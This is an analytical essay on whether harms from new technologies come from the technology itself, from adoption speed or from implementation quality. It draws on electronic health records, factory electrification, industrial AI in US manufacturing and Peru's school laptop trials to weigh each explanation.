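# How adoption speed and implementation quality shaped past technology outcomes, and what that implies for AI

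## What does it mean to say that the rollout, not the technology, did the harm?

When a new technology disappoints its buyers or hurts people, observers often blame the way it spread rather than the technology itself. Economists call this spread across users, firms or countries over time diffusion. Observers may blame adoption speed, which is how quickly the technology goes from few users to most of its eventual users, in one organisation or a whole economy. Or they may blame implementation quality, which is how well an organisation introduces the technology, through training, testing, redesign of work, support and the repair of faults. People have given both explanations for problems with electric motors in factories, laptops in schools, computer records in hospitals and new computer systems in government offices, and both now come up in discussions of artificial intelligence.

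Doctors took up AI soon after an unhappy experience with electronic health records, the software that replaced paper charts. The HITECH Act, a 2009 US law, offered hospitals payments for adopting and using these records. Adoption became widespread, and *Déjà Vu* (Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came with burnout among clinicians, workarounds, and mixed effects on safety and quality. The American Medical Association found that the share of physicians using some type of AI tool in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024.

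It is now common advice to avoid repeating the mistakes of the rollout of electronic records with AI. Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026) argue in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* that the harms of electronic records "largely reflect design and implementation failures", and that AI will disappoint in the same way unless hospitals train their staff and fit the tools into the working day.

People who urge health care to avoid repeating the mistakes of electronic health records with AI disagree about what those mistakes were. Robeznieks, in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*, quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, who blames the absence of doctors from the design, development and deployment of the records. Ehrenfeld had watched a surgical trainee help an 81-year-old patient sit up and lean over her trolley to sign a consent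 form on a wheeled computer, when a signature pad would have done. S. Yin Ho, a former health-software executive whose book is the subject of DHInsights' *AI in healthcare risks repeating the mistakes that made EHRs a burden* (2026), thinks billing and compliance took over the records. Poon and colleagues worry that AI changes faster than records did and that staff have less capacity to absorb new work. These problems need different remedies, since training staff would not fix software that serves the billing department, and delaying a rollout would not put a doctor on the design team.

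### Three claims in one complaint

To test the complaint, one has to break it into three claims that could each turn out false.

The technology claim is that the product does harm however it is used, so only redesign or withdrawal would remove the harm, not careful training or a slower timetable. The implementation claim is that a poor introduction does the harm at any speed, so an organisation that trains nobody does as badly over five years as over five months. The speed claim is that a fast switch does the harm because it leaves no time to train people, test the system or repair its faults, so a bigger training budget would not save a hurried project.

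Harm from a technology and harm from its rollout call for different policies. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, quotes the association's chief executive, who wants physicians to be able to trust that someone has rigorously evaluated AI systems before they reach patients. Such evaluation guards against bad products, but it does much less to prevent harm when a hospital introduces a sound product badly.

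An organisation's go-live is the date it starts working on a new system. In a single-date switchover, everyone moves at once. In a staged rollout, groups move in succession, with a check after each and the option to stop. Staging is separate from speed, since a hospital could stage a rollout over six weeks, or prepare for four years and then switch everyone overnight. Pace matters most when a rollout is irreversible, meaning that people cannot return to the old technology once they know about the harm.

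Maw and colleagues group design failures with implementation failures and contrast both with what the technology could offer in principle. By that definition no technology could be at fault, since one can always imagine a better-designed version. To be testable, the claim that the rollout did the harm has to define the technology as the product its makers delivered. If a consent form on wheels frustrates staff in every hospital, whether or not they were trained, the product is at fault.

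Adoption needs a definition too, because the decision to use a technology and its actual use can differ widely. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, define adoption as the intent, initial decision or action to employ something new. They distinguish it from penetration, the share of eligible people who receive the new thing, and from fidelity, how closely staff carry it out as its designers intended. *Embracing dynamic public health policy impacts in infectious diseases responses* uses "uptake" for actual use and "adoption" for the decision to recommend. If a hospital signs a contract for a new system in January but its doctors keep writing on paper until December, it has adopted the system quickly but barely used it.

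AI in hospitals often shows the reverse pattern. In a survey cited by Maw and colleagues, two-thirds of hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) said they used AI platforms, largely without their health systems having integrated them. Anyone who dated adoption by contracts would count many of these hospitals as non-adopters.

### Why the claims are hard to separate

Early adopters are rarely a fair sample of those who follow. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 randomised trials of one programme, covering 8.6 million US households, in which electricity companies mailed people reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used the first ten sites to predict savings at the next 101, adjusting for household characteristics, and overestimated them by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. According to a World Bank blog post, the average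 saving was 1.7% at the first ten sites and 1.2% at the later ones.

The average effect fell largely because of who signed up when. Companies in environmentally minded areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more. Many companies also began with their heaviest users, who cut back the most, and added other households later. Someone who saw only the falling averages might have concluded that the programme had spread too fast, or that the companies that joined later ran it carelessly. Allcott notes that early adopters can also benefit less, because an innovative organisation may already have so many good programmes that one more adds little.

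Two large trials in the 1990s found that carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck, was relatively effective. Only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates could take part. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, and a 1998 study that Allcott describes found significantly higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials. Some patients at those hospitals might have done better with drugs. So the same technology can work well in the places that tested it and still do harm in some that adopted it later.

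Speed and quality are also hard to separate, since an organisation that brings its go-live forward by a year loses a year of training and testing. Lee, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Healthcare Information Technology and Hospital Performance*, studied US hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and found that those with a greater variety of information technologies performed better, while those with higher "velocity" performed worse. Lee (2021), in a dissertation covering more than 3,300 hospitals, explains velocity as the pace at which a hospital adds technologies, not how fast any one of them spreads. The association fits the claim that speed does harm, but it fits equally well if struggling hospitals bought systems in a rush, or if fast buyers skimped on training that they had time to give.

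Hindsight can also bias judgments of implementation quality. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to rate decisions in medical scenarios that ended well or badly. People rated the same decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations lower after a bad outcome, a large gap. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. Anyone who calls a system "badly implemented" after reading about its collapse could make the same error. If people call every failure badly implemented and no success, the claim that bad implementation caused the failures becomes true by definition.

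One remedy is to grade the implementation before anyone knows the result. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019) did this for a trial in 33 British general practices, in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result of the 3D*. The trial tested a way of organising care, supported by a computer template, for people with three or more long-term conditions. Sixteen practices were to give each patient two comprehensive reviews, while seventeen carried on as usual. The team distinguished intervention failure, where staff deliver the intervention as intended and it does not help, from implementation failure, where staff do not deliver it adequately.

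Before seeing the trial's results, the team found that 49% of patients had received both reviews and 30% had received only part of what the trial intended. Just before the results came out, they correctly predicted that patients would report better care but no better quality of life. They concluded that the design and the delivery had both failed, and that the two failures were linked. Practices had lost staff, which was bad luck that hurt delivery. But many clinicians also saw little point in a second full review within the year, a flaw in the design that then damaged delivery.

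### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 200 hospitals install the same record system, 100 within three months and 100 over two years. Researchers then count medication errors per 1,000 admissions. The figures are invented.

| Invented error rates | Well prepared | Badly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 14 | 24 |
| Slow | 10 | 20 |

At equal preparation, going fast costs 4 extra errors. At equal speed, bad preparation costs 10.

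Now suppose the best-run hospitals adopt fast, so that 90 of the 100 fast adopters are well prepared but only 30 of the 100 slow ones are. The fast group averages 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 24 = 15 errors, and the slow group averages 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17. A raw comparison makes fast adoption look safer by 2 errors, although speed added 4 errors at well-prepared and poorly prepared hospitals alike.

Now suppose only the mix of prepared and unprepared hospitals changes. A government deadline pushes unprepared hospitals to adopt quickly, so 20% of the fast adopters are well prepared, compared with 80% of the slow ones. The fast group now averages 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 24 = 22, and the slow group averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The gap is 10, of which 4 is the effect of speed among equally prepared hospitals.

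Whether speed also caused the other 6 depends on why the fast hospitals were unprepared, which the table doesn't show. If they would have trained their staff but the deadline left no time, speed caused the whole gap of 10, and a researcher who compares only equally prepared hospitals will underestimate its effect. If they would not have trained anyone even with two years to prepare, speed caused 4 and poor management caused the other 6.

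The table also lacks a row for hospitals that stayed on paper. If similar hospitals on paper had 12 errors, the slow and well-prepared adopters had fewer errors than they did, and the technology claim fails. If the paper hospitals had 8, even the most careful adopters had more errors, and the technology claim looks much stronger.

### Comparisons that help

The most direct evidence comes from comparing different ways of introducing the same technology. Maw and colleagues cite two randomised trials of AI as an aid to diagnosis. In the 2024 trial, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and the model working alone did better than the doctors. In the 2026 trial, doctors received targeted training and followed a set order of work, consulting the AI either first or second, and their accuracy improved markedly. This supports the claim that implementation made the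 difference, though not decisively, because the doctors, the cases and the AI itself may also have differed between the trials.

How long harm lasts also helps show whether the rollout or the technology caused it. Harm that comes from unfamiliarity should shrink as people learn and managers repair faults. Economists use the term productivity J-curve for the resulting pattern, in which measured performance falls after adoption and then rises above its starting level. In a firm or an economy, the measure is often total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital. The rise may come only after complementary investment, which is spending on the skills, layout, procedures and software that a technology needs to deliver its benefits. Harm that persists for years among trained staff suggests that the technology is the cause, though harm will also last in an organisation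 that never trains anyone.

Some technologies bring benefits before they cause problems. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the AI coding tool Cursor, found that it sped up open-source software projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. An evaluation that stopped early would have found only the increase in speed.

Random assignment addresses selection because, if a lottery decides which hospitals roll out a technology quickly and which slowly, the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. A second lottery could decide who gets extra training. Such experiments are scarce. Proctor and colleagues reviewed 400 studies of implementation, of which two-thirds were observational and about a fifth were experiments. Only 22 examined how the quality or reach of implementation related to patients' clinical outcomes, and none examined safety.

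Without a lottery, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in adopters with the change in similar non-adopters. Suppose errors rise from 12 to 15 at hospitals that adopt and from 10 to 11 at those that don't. Comparing the two groups only after adoption suggests that the technology caused 4 extra errors. Difference-in-differences gives (15 − 12) − (11 − 10) = 2, because it removes both the adopters' higher starting point and the rise that both groups shared.

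The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the average gap between the two groups would have stayed constant without the technology. If adopters were already getting worse relative to non-adopters, the estimate will wrongly include that decline in the technology's effect. Researchers therefore check the trends before adoption and match adopters with similar non-adopters. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes a weaker assumption. If the gap was already widening at a steady rate, researchers project that trend forward and count only the departure from it as the effect.

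Different adoption dates also make a J-curve harder to measure. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* explains that the standard regression can then give biased estimates if effects change over time, partly because it uses earlier adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If the earlier adopters are recovering from their own dip, the later adopters' dip looks deeper than it is. Newer estimators avoid this by using only observations not yet affected by the technology to predict what each adopter would have done without it.

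The reliability of such methods without random assignment seems to vary by setting. Cappers, Jin and colleagues, in *Go for the Silver*, checked them against large randomised experiments in electricity pricing and found that difference-in-differences tended to underestimate the true effect. *Lurking Inferential Monsters* (2019) compared randomised and non-randomised estimates 14 times in UK schools and found no substantial selection bias, but it warns that hidden differences may still influence who chooses more radical interventions. That warning may apply to hospitals, since moving a whole hospital to new software in one night is probably a more radical choice than most schools ever face.

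## Why did electric motors take decades to pay off in factories, and do firms still go through the same dip?

Economists who expect AI to disappoint before it raises productivity often cite the electric motor. American factories began using motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David compared that delay to the slow returns from computers. The usual explanation is that manufacturers bought motors long before they redesigned their factories around them. Much of that account holds up, but newer studies of counties and individual factories suggest that the factories that did electrify gained fairly quickly. The long delay may therefore have had more to do with how slowly electrification spread than with how slowly it helped the factories that adopted it.

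### From one engine to a motor on each machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, even if the work called for a different order. The whole network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. Workers in a large plant had to fill thousands of oil drippers.

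The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement, beside the steam engines the motors replaced, and brought in power from a dam upriver. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts as before, so only the mill's source of power had changed. Energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of each unit of output, so even a large saving on fuel did little to reduce total costs.

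In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, ran 43 motors in perhaps 40 departments. Managers could shut down a department that had no work and put machines that did related jobs in the same room. Separate motors also made it easier to power buildings like the Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory, whose six wings at right angles to the main building would have been very awkward to drive from one line shaft. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%.

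The last step, which engineers called unit drive, put a separate motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant with less carrying back and forth. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories with a linear layout. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those figures came from manufacturers who had already switched and were addressing fellow engineers,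 so they probably overrepresent successes.

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, was expensive. A motor driving a group of machines has to meet only their average load, because they rarely all work hard at once, while a motor driving a single machine has to meet that machine's peak load. Unit drive could therefore require five to seven times as much total motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. A General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926.

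### Slow spread, sudden surge

Devine gives electric motors' share of the total power capacity for driving factory machinery, from census figures:

| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | over 53% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

Motor capacity grew even more in absolute terms, from about 475,000 horsepower in 1899 to 33.8 million in 1929, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. These figures measure what the motors could deliver. Unit drive needed far more capacity for the same work, so the later shares somewhat overstate how much of the work electricity did.

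Productivity barely rose between 1899 and 1919, even though electricity's share of factory power increased by almost fifty percentage points. David and Wright describe some three decades in which manufacturing's total factor productivity, its output relative to inputs of labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, although electricity's share rose by only another 25 points. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few exceptional industries cannot explain it. On Devine's figures, output per hour worked grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after.

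The standard explanation is that electricity's share of factory power rose early, but unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, came late. Until the First World War, most electrified factories had new motors in old buildings with old layouts. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s, when firms were building many new plants.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to existing factories that still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing steam mill can make a batch of cloth for $100 in running costs. An electric mill would run at $80 a batch, but building it would cost the equivalent of $30 a batch. The steam mill's owner compares $100 with $110 and keeps the steam engine until the mill wears out. A newcomer must pay to build a mill either way. If a steam mill costs as much to build as an electric one, the newcomer compares $130 with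 $110 and chooses electricity. Both decisions are sensible, so slow adoption does not by itself show that managers were slow to understand the technology.

Cheap power also arrived late. Utility rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917. Factories generated 64% of the electricity for their own motors in 1909, but by 1919 they bought 57% of it from utilities. Manufacturers also lacked know-how, which some utilities tried to supply. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free because, Devine writes, the productivity gains from conversion did not come automatically. This was implementation support, as defined in section 1, bundled with the power.

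David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to electricity. The war and then the immigration laws of 1920 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer. Experienced staff were worth more in a factory with one continuous flow of materials because it is easy to disrupt. The higher wages and the new layouts therefore probably reinforced each other. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) later re-estimated American productivity from 1899 to 1941 with better data on industries and on the quality of labour. Growth accounting by David and by Bakker's team attributes a quarter to a half of manufacturing productivity growth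 in the 1920s to electrification.

### What happened inside the factories

For a long time nobody could check this account against individual factories, because the original returns of the census of manufactures for these years no longer exist. Researchers had only national totals, so they could not tell a factory that electrified and gained nothing for twenty years from one that waited twenty years to electrify.

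*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studies industries within counties from 1890 to 1940. If electricity raises productivity, industries that already used a lot of energy before electrification should pull ahead of other industries most strongly in counties that happened to be near early hydroelectric plants. The paper finds that they did, with rapid and long-lasting gains in output per worker, which it contrasts with the established narrative. Capital investment and organisational changes followed quickly. Productivity rose without employment growth where firms had been large to begin with, while output and employment both grew where firms had been small.

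County figures combine old factories that converted with new ones built for electricity, so they can't show how existing plants fared. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) comes closer, using reports that manufacturers filed with North Carolina's labour department between 1905 and 1926. Its main sample follows 714 cotton mills over time. Electricity powered 5% of them in 1905 and 83% by 1926.

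In a simple comparison, electrified mills had 12% higher total factor productivity than the rest. Damron then compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, which removes any permanent advantage such as a talented manager. The gain shrank to about 9%, so permanent advantages explain some of the original gap but not most of it. Output per worker rose by about 10%. Extra machinery and power per worker explain little of the gain. The mills also didn't switch to better cloth or add night shifts, two other benefits that people have credited to electricity. By elimination, Damron points to the rearrangement of the factory.

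Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than mills with none, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water were only about 3% more productive, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is the best quantitative support for the claim that half-hearted implementation wasted the benefits of electric motors. It is weaker evidence than the main result because it compares different mills, and those that electrified fully may have been better run from the start.

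Damron also collected data on factories in other industries. Among the 1,140 that could be traced from 1915 to 1920, electrifying raised output per worker by about 25%. Across all the factories, those with electricity produced almost 50% more per worker than those without, after adjusting for size, capital and the make-up of the workforce. Damron takes the difference between the two estimates to mean that established factories could not get the full benefit without a redesign or a new building. It could also mean that better firms chose electricity.

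If a mill gained within a few years of converting, the forty years were mostly the time motors took to spread from one factory to the next. As a rough calculation, if every factory had gained Damron's 9% on the day it electrified, manufacturing as a whole would have gained about 4% between 1899 and 1919, when the electric share rose by 48 percentage points. That is about 0.2% a year, too little to notice in national statistics. Slow growth in the totals is therefore compatible with no delay inside the factories.

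The same calculation fails for the 1920s. Another 25 percentage points of electrification, with a 9% gain per conversion, would add a little over 2%, but manufacturing's total factor productivity rose by about 76% in that decade, on the estimates David and Wright use. Even a quarter of that rise is far more than conversions like those in North Carolina could deliver. Gains in other industries may have been larger, and many factories probably went from partial to full electrification, which the power shares don't measure. New plants must also have contributed a good deal. The older account is still persuasive for this decade, because more factories buying motors can't explain the whole rise.

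Damron's evidence on who adopted also supports the explanation that waiting was sensible. Steam-powered mills in the sample switched sooner than mills on water power, which was cheap to keep running. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, as were those owned by corporations, which had more capital. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it switched. Of 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did without electricity. Three of those had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified.

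Almost all of this evidence concerns delayed benefits rather than damage. The main loss from slow electrification was the goods that factories could have made but didn't. Workers did have some grounds for complaint. In the cotton mills, the best-paid men earned about 4.5% more after electrification and the best-paid women about 3% more, while the lowest-paid workers gained nothing. Across the other industries, wages made up a share of output almost 4 percentage points lower in electrified factories than in other factories, though the average wage was higher. Textile workers in the 1920s also protested that employers made them tend more machines. But no one has shown that workers or owners fared worse in factories that electrified quickly than in those that electrified slowly. The case is good evidence that redesign affects the size of the gains, but it provides almost no evidence on whether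 speed causes harm.

Damron's estimate is also poor evidence for a dip. It averages all the years after a mill converted, so it could hide a bad first year but hardly a loss lasting most of a decade. The idea that adopters get worse before they get better rests on other work.

### How a dip can appear in the accounts

The productivity J-curve comes from a 2021 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which find uses in most industries and keep improving. According to the summary in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), they argue that these technologies need complementary investment, which firms record as a running cost even though it buys an asset.

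Growth accounting shows why this matters. Call the output that statisticians count Y, and call the complementary investment that they miss N. The firm's full output is Q = Y + N. The firm makes Q with machines K, labour L and a stock of know-how U, which past investment N has built up. Let A be true total factor productivity, write g for a growth rate, and let a, b and u be the shares of income that machines, labour and know-how earn. Then

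g(Q) = g(A) + a × g(K) + b × g(L) + u × g(U).

Now keep the number of machines and workers constant. Statisticians who see neither N nor U will treat all growth in Y as growth in productivity. If N makes up a share s of full output, then g(Q) = (1 − s) × g(Y) + s × g(N), and rearranging gives

measured productivity growth = [g(A) + u × g(U) − s × g(N)] ÷ (1 − s).

Measured productivity contains two errors that work in opposite directions. When a technology is new, firms rapidly increase their investment in know-how, so s × g(N) is large. They have little know-how yet, so u × g(U) is small, and measured productivity falls even if A has not changed. Later, investment levels off and g(N) drops towards zero, while the accumulated know-how raises output. Statisticians count the extra output but not the know-how that helped produce it, so they record a surge in productivity.

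To illustrate the dip with invented numbers, suppose a factory sells $10 million of goods a year. For three years it moves a tenth of its people and machines from production to designing and practising a new way of working, which creates $1 million of know-how each year. Every $1 million of know-how adds $0.3 million to output in each later year.

| Year | Goods sold ($m) | Know-how created ($m) | Know-how already in use ($m) | Measured productivity |
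|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 93 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 96 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 0 | 3.0 | 109 |

True productivity is the same in every row. In year 1 the factory made $10 million of output, but $1 million of that was know-how it kept. In year 4 it made more because it had an extra input. The owners still take in less cash during the dip, and they don't recover the sales they gave up until year 6. An evaluation in year 3 would have found only losses.

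*AITG* reports that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's correction for such investment in the United States puts total factor productivity in 2017 at 15.9% above the official measure. Most of this investment cannot be observed directly, so the correction depends heavily on the method used to estimate its value.

The dip could also be real. Suppose that moving the machines in year 1 stops production for several weeks and costs the factory another $0.5 million of goods. The factory now sells $8.5 million, so its output is only $9.5 million even after counting the $1 million of know-how, and productivity has fallen by 5%. Economists call the lost output an adjustment cost. The boundary between the two explanations is blurry, since one could count the lost output as part of the cost of the new layout. But better statistics would remove only the dip that comes from uncounted know-how, while shrinking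 the one that comes from lost production would take better implementation.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse disappointing results, since any of them could be the bottom of a J, and people who sell or promote a technology will be tempted to say so. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the curve on the grounds that firms have the tools but lack the practices for specifying and checking the work. *AITG* describes the returns on AI as real but delayed. Such claims are testable only if they come with a date by which gains should appear, or with direct evidence of the complementary investment and the disruption. *AITG* gives a timeline for firms, with costs in the first 12 to 18 months and benefits building up over 24 to 42 months. According to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma,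 2026), Brynjolfsson now thinks the upswing has arrived for the economy as a whole.

### AI in American factories

The most direct evidence of a dip comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* by McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). The team worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021. Managers at about 28,500 plants reported whether they used AI in six functions, such as quality control and maintenance, and which technologies they had, such as machine vision or AI-enabled robots. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, then tracks their growth to 2021.

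These dates come before ChatGPT, so the study covers predictive systems on the factory floor and provides no direct evidence about language models. After weighting to represent all US plants, 22.8% used any AI in 2021, and AI covered only about 8% of production. The barriers to using AI that plant managers cited most often were cost (43%) and the lack of a use for it (28%). *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

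The researchers estimated the effect of AI on productivity in three ways. Each figure below is the loss associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, which is a sizeable increase because more than three-quarters of plants used no AI.

| Comparison | Loss in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, after adjusting for size, industry, management, other technology and capital | 1.3% |
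| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI skills | 44% |

The first row shows clear selection. Before any adjustment for size, plants with more AI had about 10% more value added, mostly because they were bigger. The advantage disappeared in comparisons of similarly sized plants in the same industry, and became a loss after also accounting for buildings and equipment. The estimates in the second row exclude differences between firms that stay fixed over time, assuming that almost no firm used AI in 2012.

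The 44% figure needs to be interpreted carefully. It relies on an instrumental variable, a factor that pushes some plants towards a technology but should not affect their productivity in any other way. Here the factor was a manager's answer that a shortage of AI expertise was not holding the plant back. Plants that gave this answer used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower output per worker. If AI use is the only link between the answer and productivity, the effect of AI is the productivity gap divided by 0.083, or about twelve times the gap. This gives a loss of more than half in output per worker, or 44% in the version that also adjusts for capital.

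Any other link between the answer and productivity gets multiplied by twelve too. The researchers looked for one among small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the answer was not linked to more AI use. It was not linked to significantly lower productivity there either, as one would hope if there were no other link. Even so, the estimate applies only to the plants that would not have adopted AI without the skills, about 3% of the sample. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised, so they were badly placed to supply an AI system with data. McElheran and colleagues do not present 44% as the typical effect. The 1% to 2% figures are a better guide to the usual adopter, and the 44% suggests how badly things could go for plants that were not ready.

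Age made the biggest difference. Among the 55,000 firms, the estimates imply that a firm about 13 years old broke even on AI between 2012 and 2017, while younger firms gained and a 25-year-old firm, about the average age, lost around 2%. In the plant survey, which uses the skills-based method, almost all the losses were at plants at least 25 years old. Firms trying to grow by entering new markets or launching new products lost less than others. Plants that continuously make a few products also seem to have had a smaller dip, perhaps because their output is easier to predict.

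Old plants also dropped some practices that had worked. The survey measures structured management, meaning practices such as setting production targets, telling everyone what they are and regularly reviewing performance figures. At old plants, more AI use went with a fall of 0.83 standard deviations in these practices. The largest changes were that shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures less often and fewer of them knew the targets. These practices let a factory use what its workers notice. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping them would by itself lower productivity by about 32%, compared with a total loss of 68% at old plants, and conclude that this explains roughly half the loss. But losses compound, so a plant that loses 32% must then lose 53% of the remainder to end up 68% down, which puts management's share closer to a third. The 32% figure also relies on an estimate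 of the value of good management from an experiment in Indian factories, although an American estimate gives a similar 29%.

The researchers believe the dip is more than an accounting problem, largely because half-finished goods piled up, which uncounted know-how alone would not explain. Plants that took up AI because they had the skills also bought more robots and cut their workforce. These changes suggest a factory in the middle of reorganising, holding extra stock to cover interruptions. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play". However, these results rely on the same skills-based method as the 44% figure. Supply chains were also disrupted in 2021, which gave factories other reasons to hold stock, though this would distort the comparison only if it affected AI users differently from other plants.

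The upward half of the J-curve is much weaker. Firms with more AI in 2017 grew faster up to 2021, by 0.8% in employment and about 0.5% in sales for each standard deviation of AI use. But each standard deviation was also associated with a 2.6% fall in sales between 2012 and 2017. The two regressions adjust for different things, so the comparison is rough, but these figures suggest that the average adopter had recovered only a small part of the loss by 2021. The growth figures also cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues warn that the long-run effects could be worse. However, plants did better when other plants in the same firm used AI, with about 40% higher output per worker on the skills-based estimate. A firm might therefore gain from AI even if the plant that adopts it loses.

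Old factories fared badly with both electricity and AI, but in different ways. Most old mills put off electricity, which was probably the right decision for many of them while their steam engines still ran. Old plants that adopted AI did not wait, and some seem to have lost the habits that made them productive. That counts as poor implementation only if they could have kept those habits. Younger plants that adopted AI showed no similar decline, which suggests they could have. The survey data can't be used to test the claim about speed, because they don't include the year each plant started using AI or how quickly it brought AI in.

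## Did school laptop programmes fail because of the laptops or the rollout?

Studies of factories have to compare firms that chose a new technology with firms that did not, so good management can always explain part of the difference. Peru offers a better test because a lottery decided which of several hundred rural schools would receive laptops in 2009, and researchers followed the schools and their pupils for the next ten years.

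The laptops came from One Laptop per Child, a project that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in 2005. The team wanted every poor child to own a cheap, sturdy computer. It advertised a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought the most laptops, about 900,000, which puts its hardware bill near $180 million. Each laptop cost nearly half of the roughly $438 that Peru spent per primary pupil in 2008.

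The XO laptop came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, puzzles, music software and three programming environments. None of the applications taught the mathematics or language syllabus. The founders expected children to learn by exploring and by working with one another. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) point out in *Technology and Child Development* that teachers could find little on the project's website about using the laptop in lessons.

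### Ten years of results from Peru

Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) ran the first large trial, in 318 rural schools. About 15 months after delivery, schools chosen by lottery to receive laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, and the rest had 0.12. They found no gain in mathematics or language scores.

Fifteen months may be too short a trial, since teachers need time to work out what a new tool is good for, and a poor start would fit the productivity J-curve. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, tested this in 531 other schools from the same pool. The lottery had given laptops to 296 of them and left 235 as a control group. By the end of 2009 the 296 schools had about one XO per pupil. The government planned a 40-hour course for their teachers on how to operate the laptop and teach with it. Almost none of the schools had an internet connection, and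 by 2019 only about 18% did.

Second-graders across Peru sat national tests every year from 2009 to 2016. *One Laptop per Child* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports that the pooled results rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread, and a gain of 0.05 would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

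Second-graders had used the laptops for two years at most, so we can learn little from their scores about the effect of growing up with one, but we can learn whether schools were getting better at using them. If teachers had improved with practice, scores in laptop schools should have risen relative to those in control schools between 2009 and 2016. The researchers found no such trend. Pupils from the laptop schools also did no better in mathematics or reading in eighth grade.

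The government sent the control schools some XO laptops from 2011, and by 2019 they had about 0.4 per pupil. Laptops in the treatment schools began to break or go missing in 2014. Both changes narrowed the gap in laptop access between the groups. However, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that the findings hold in the early years, when the gap was largest.

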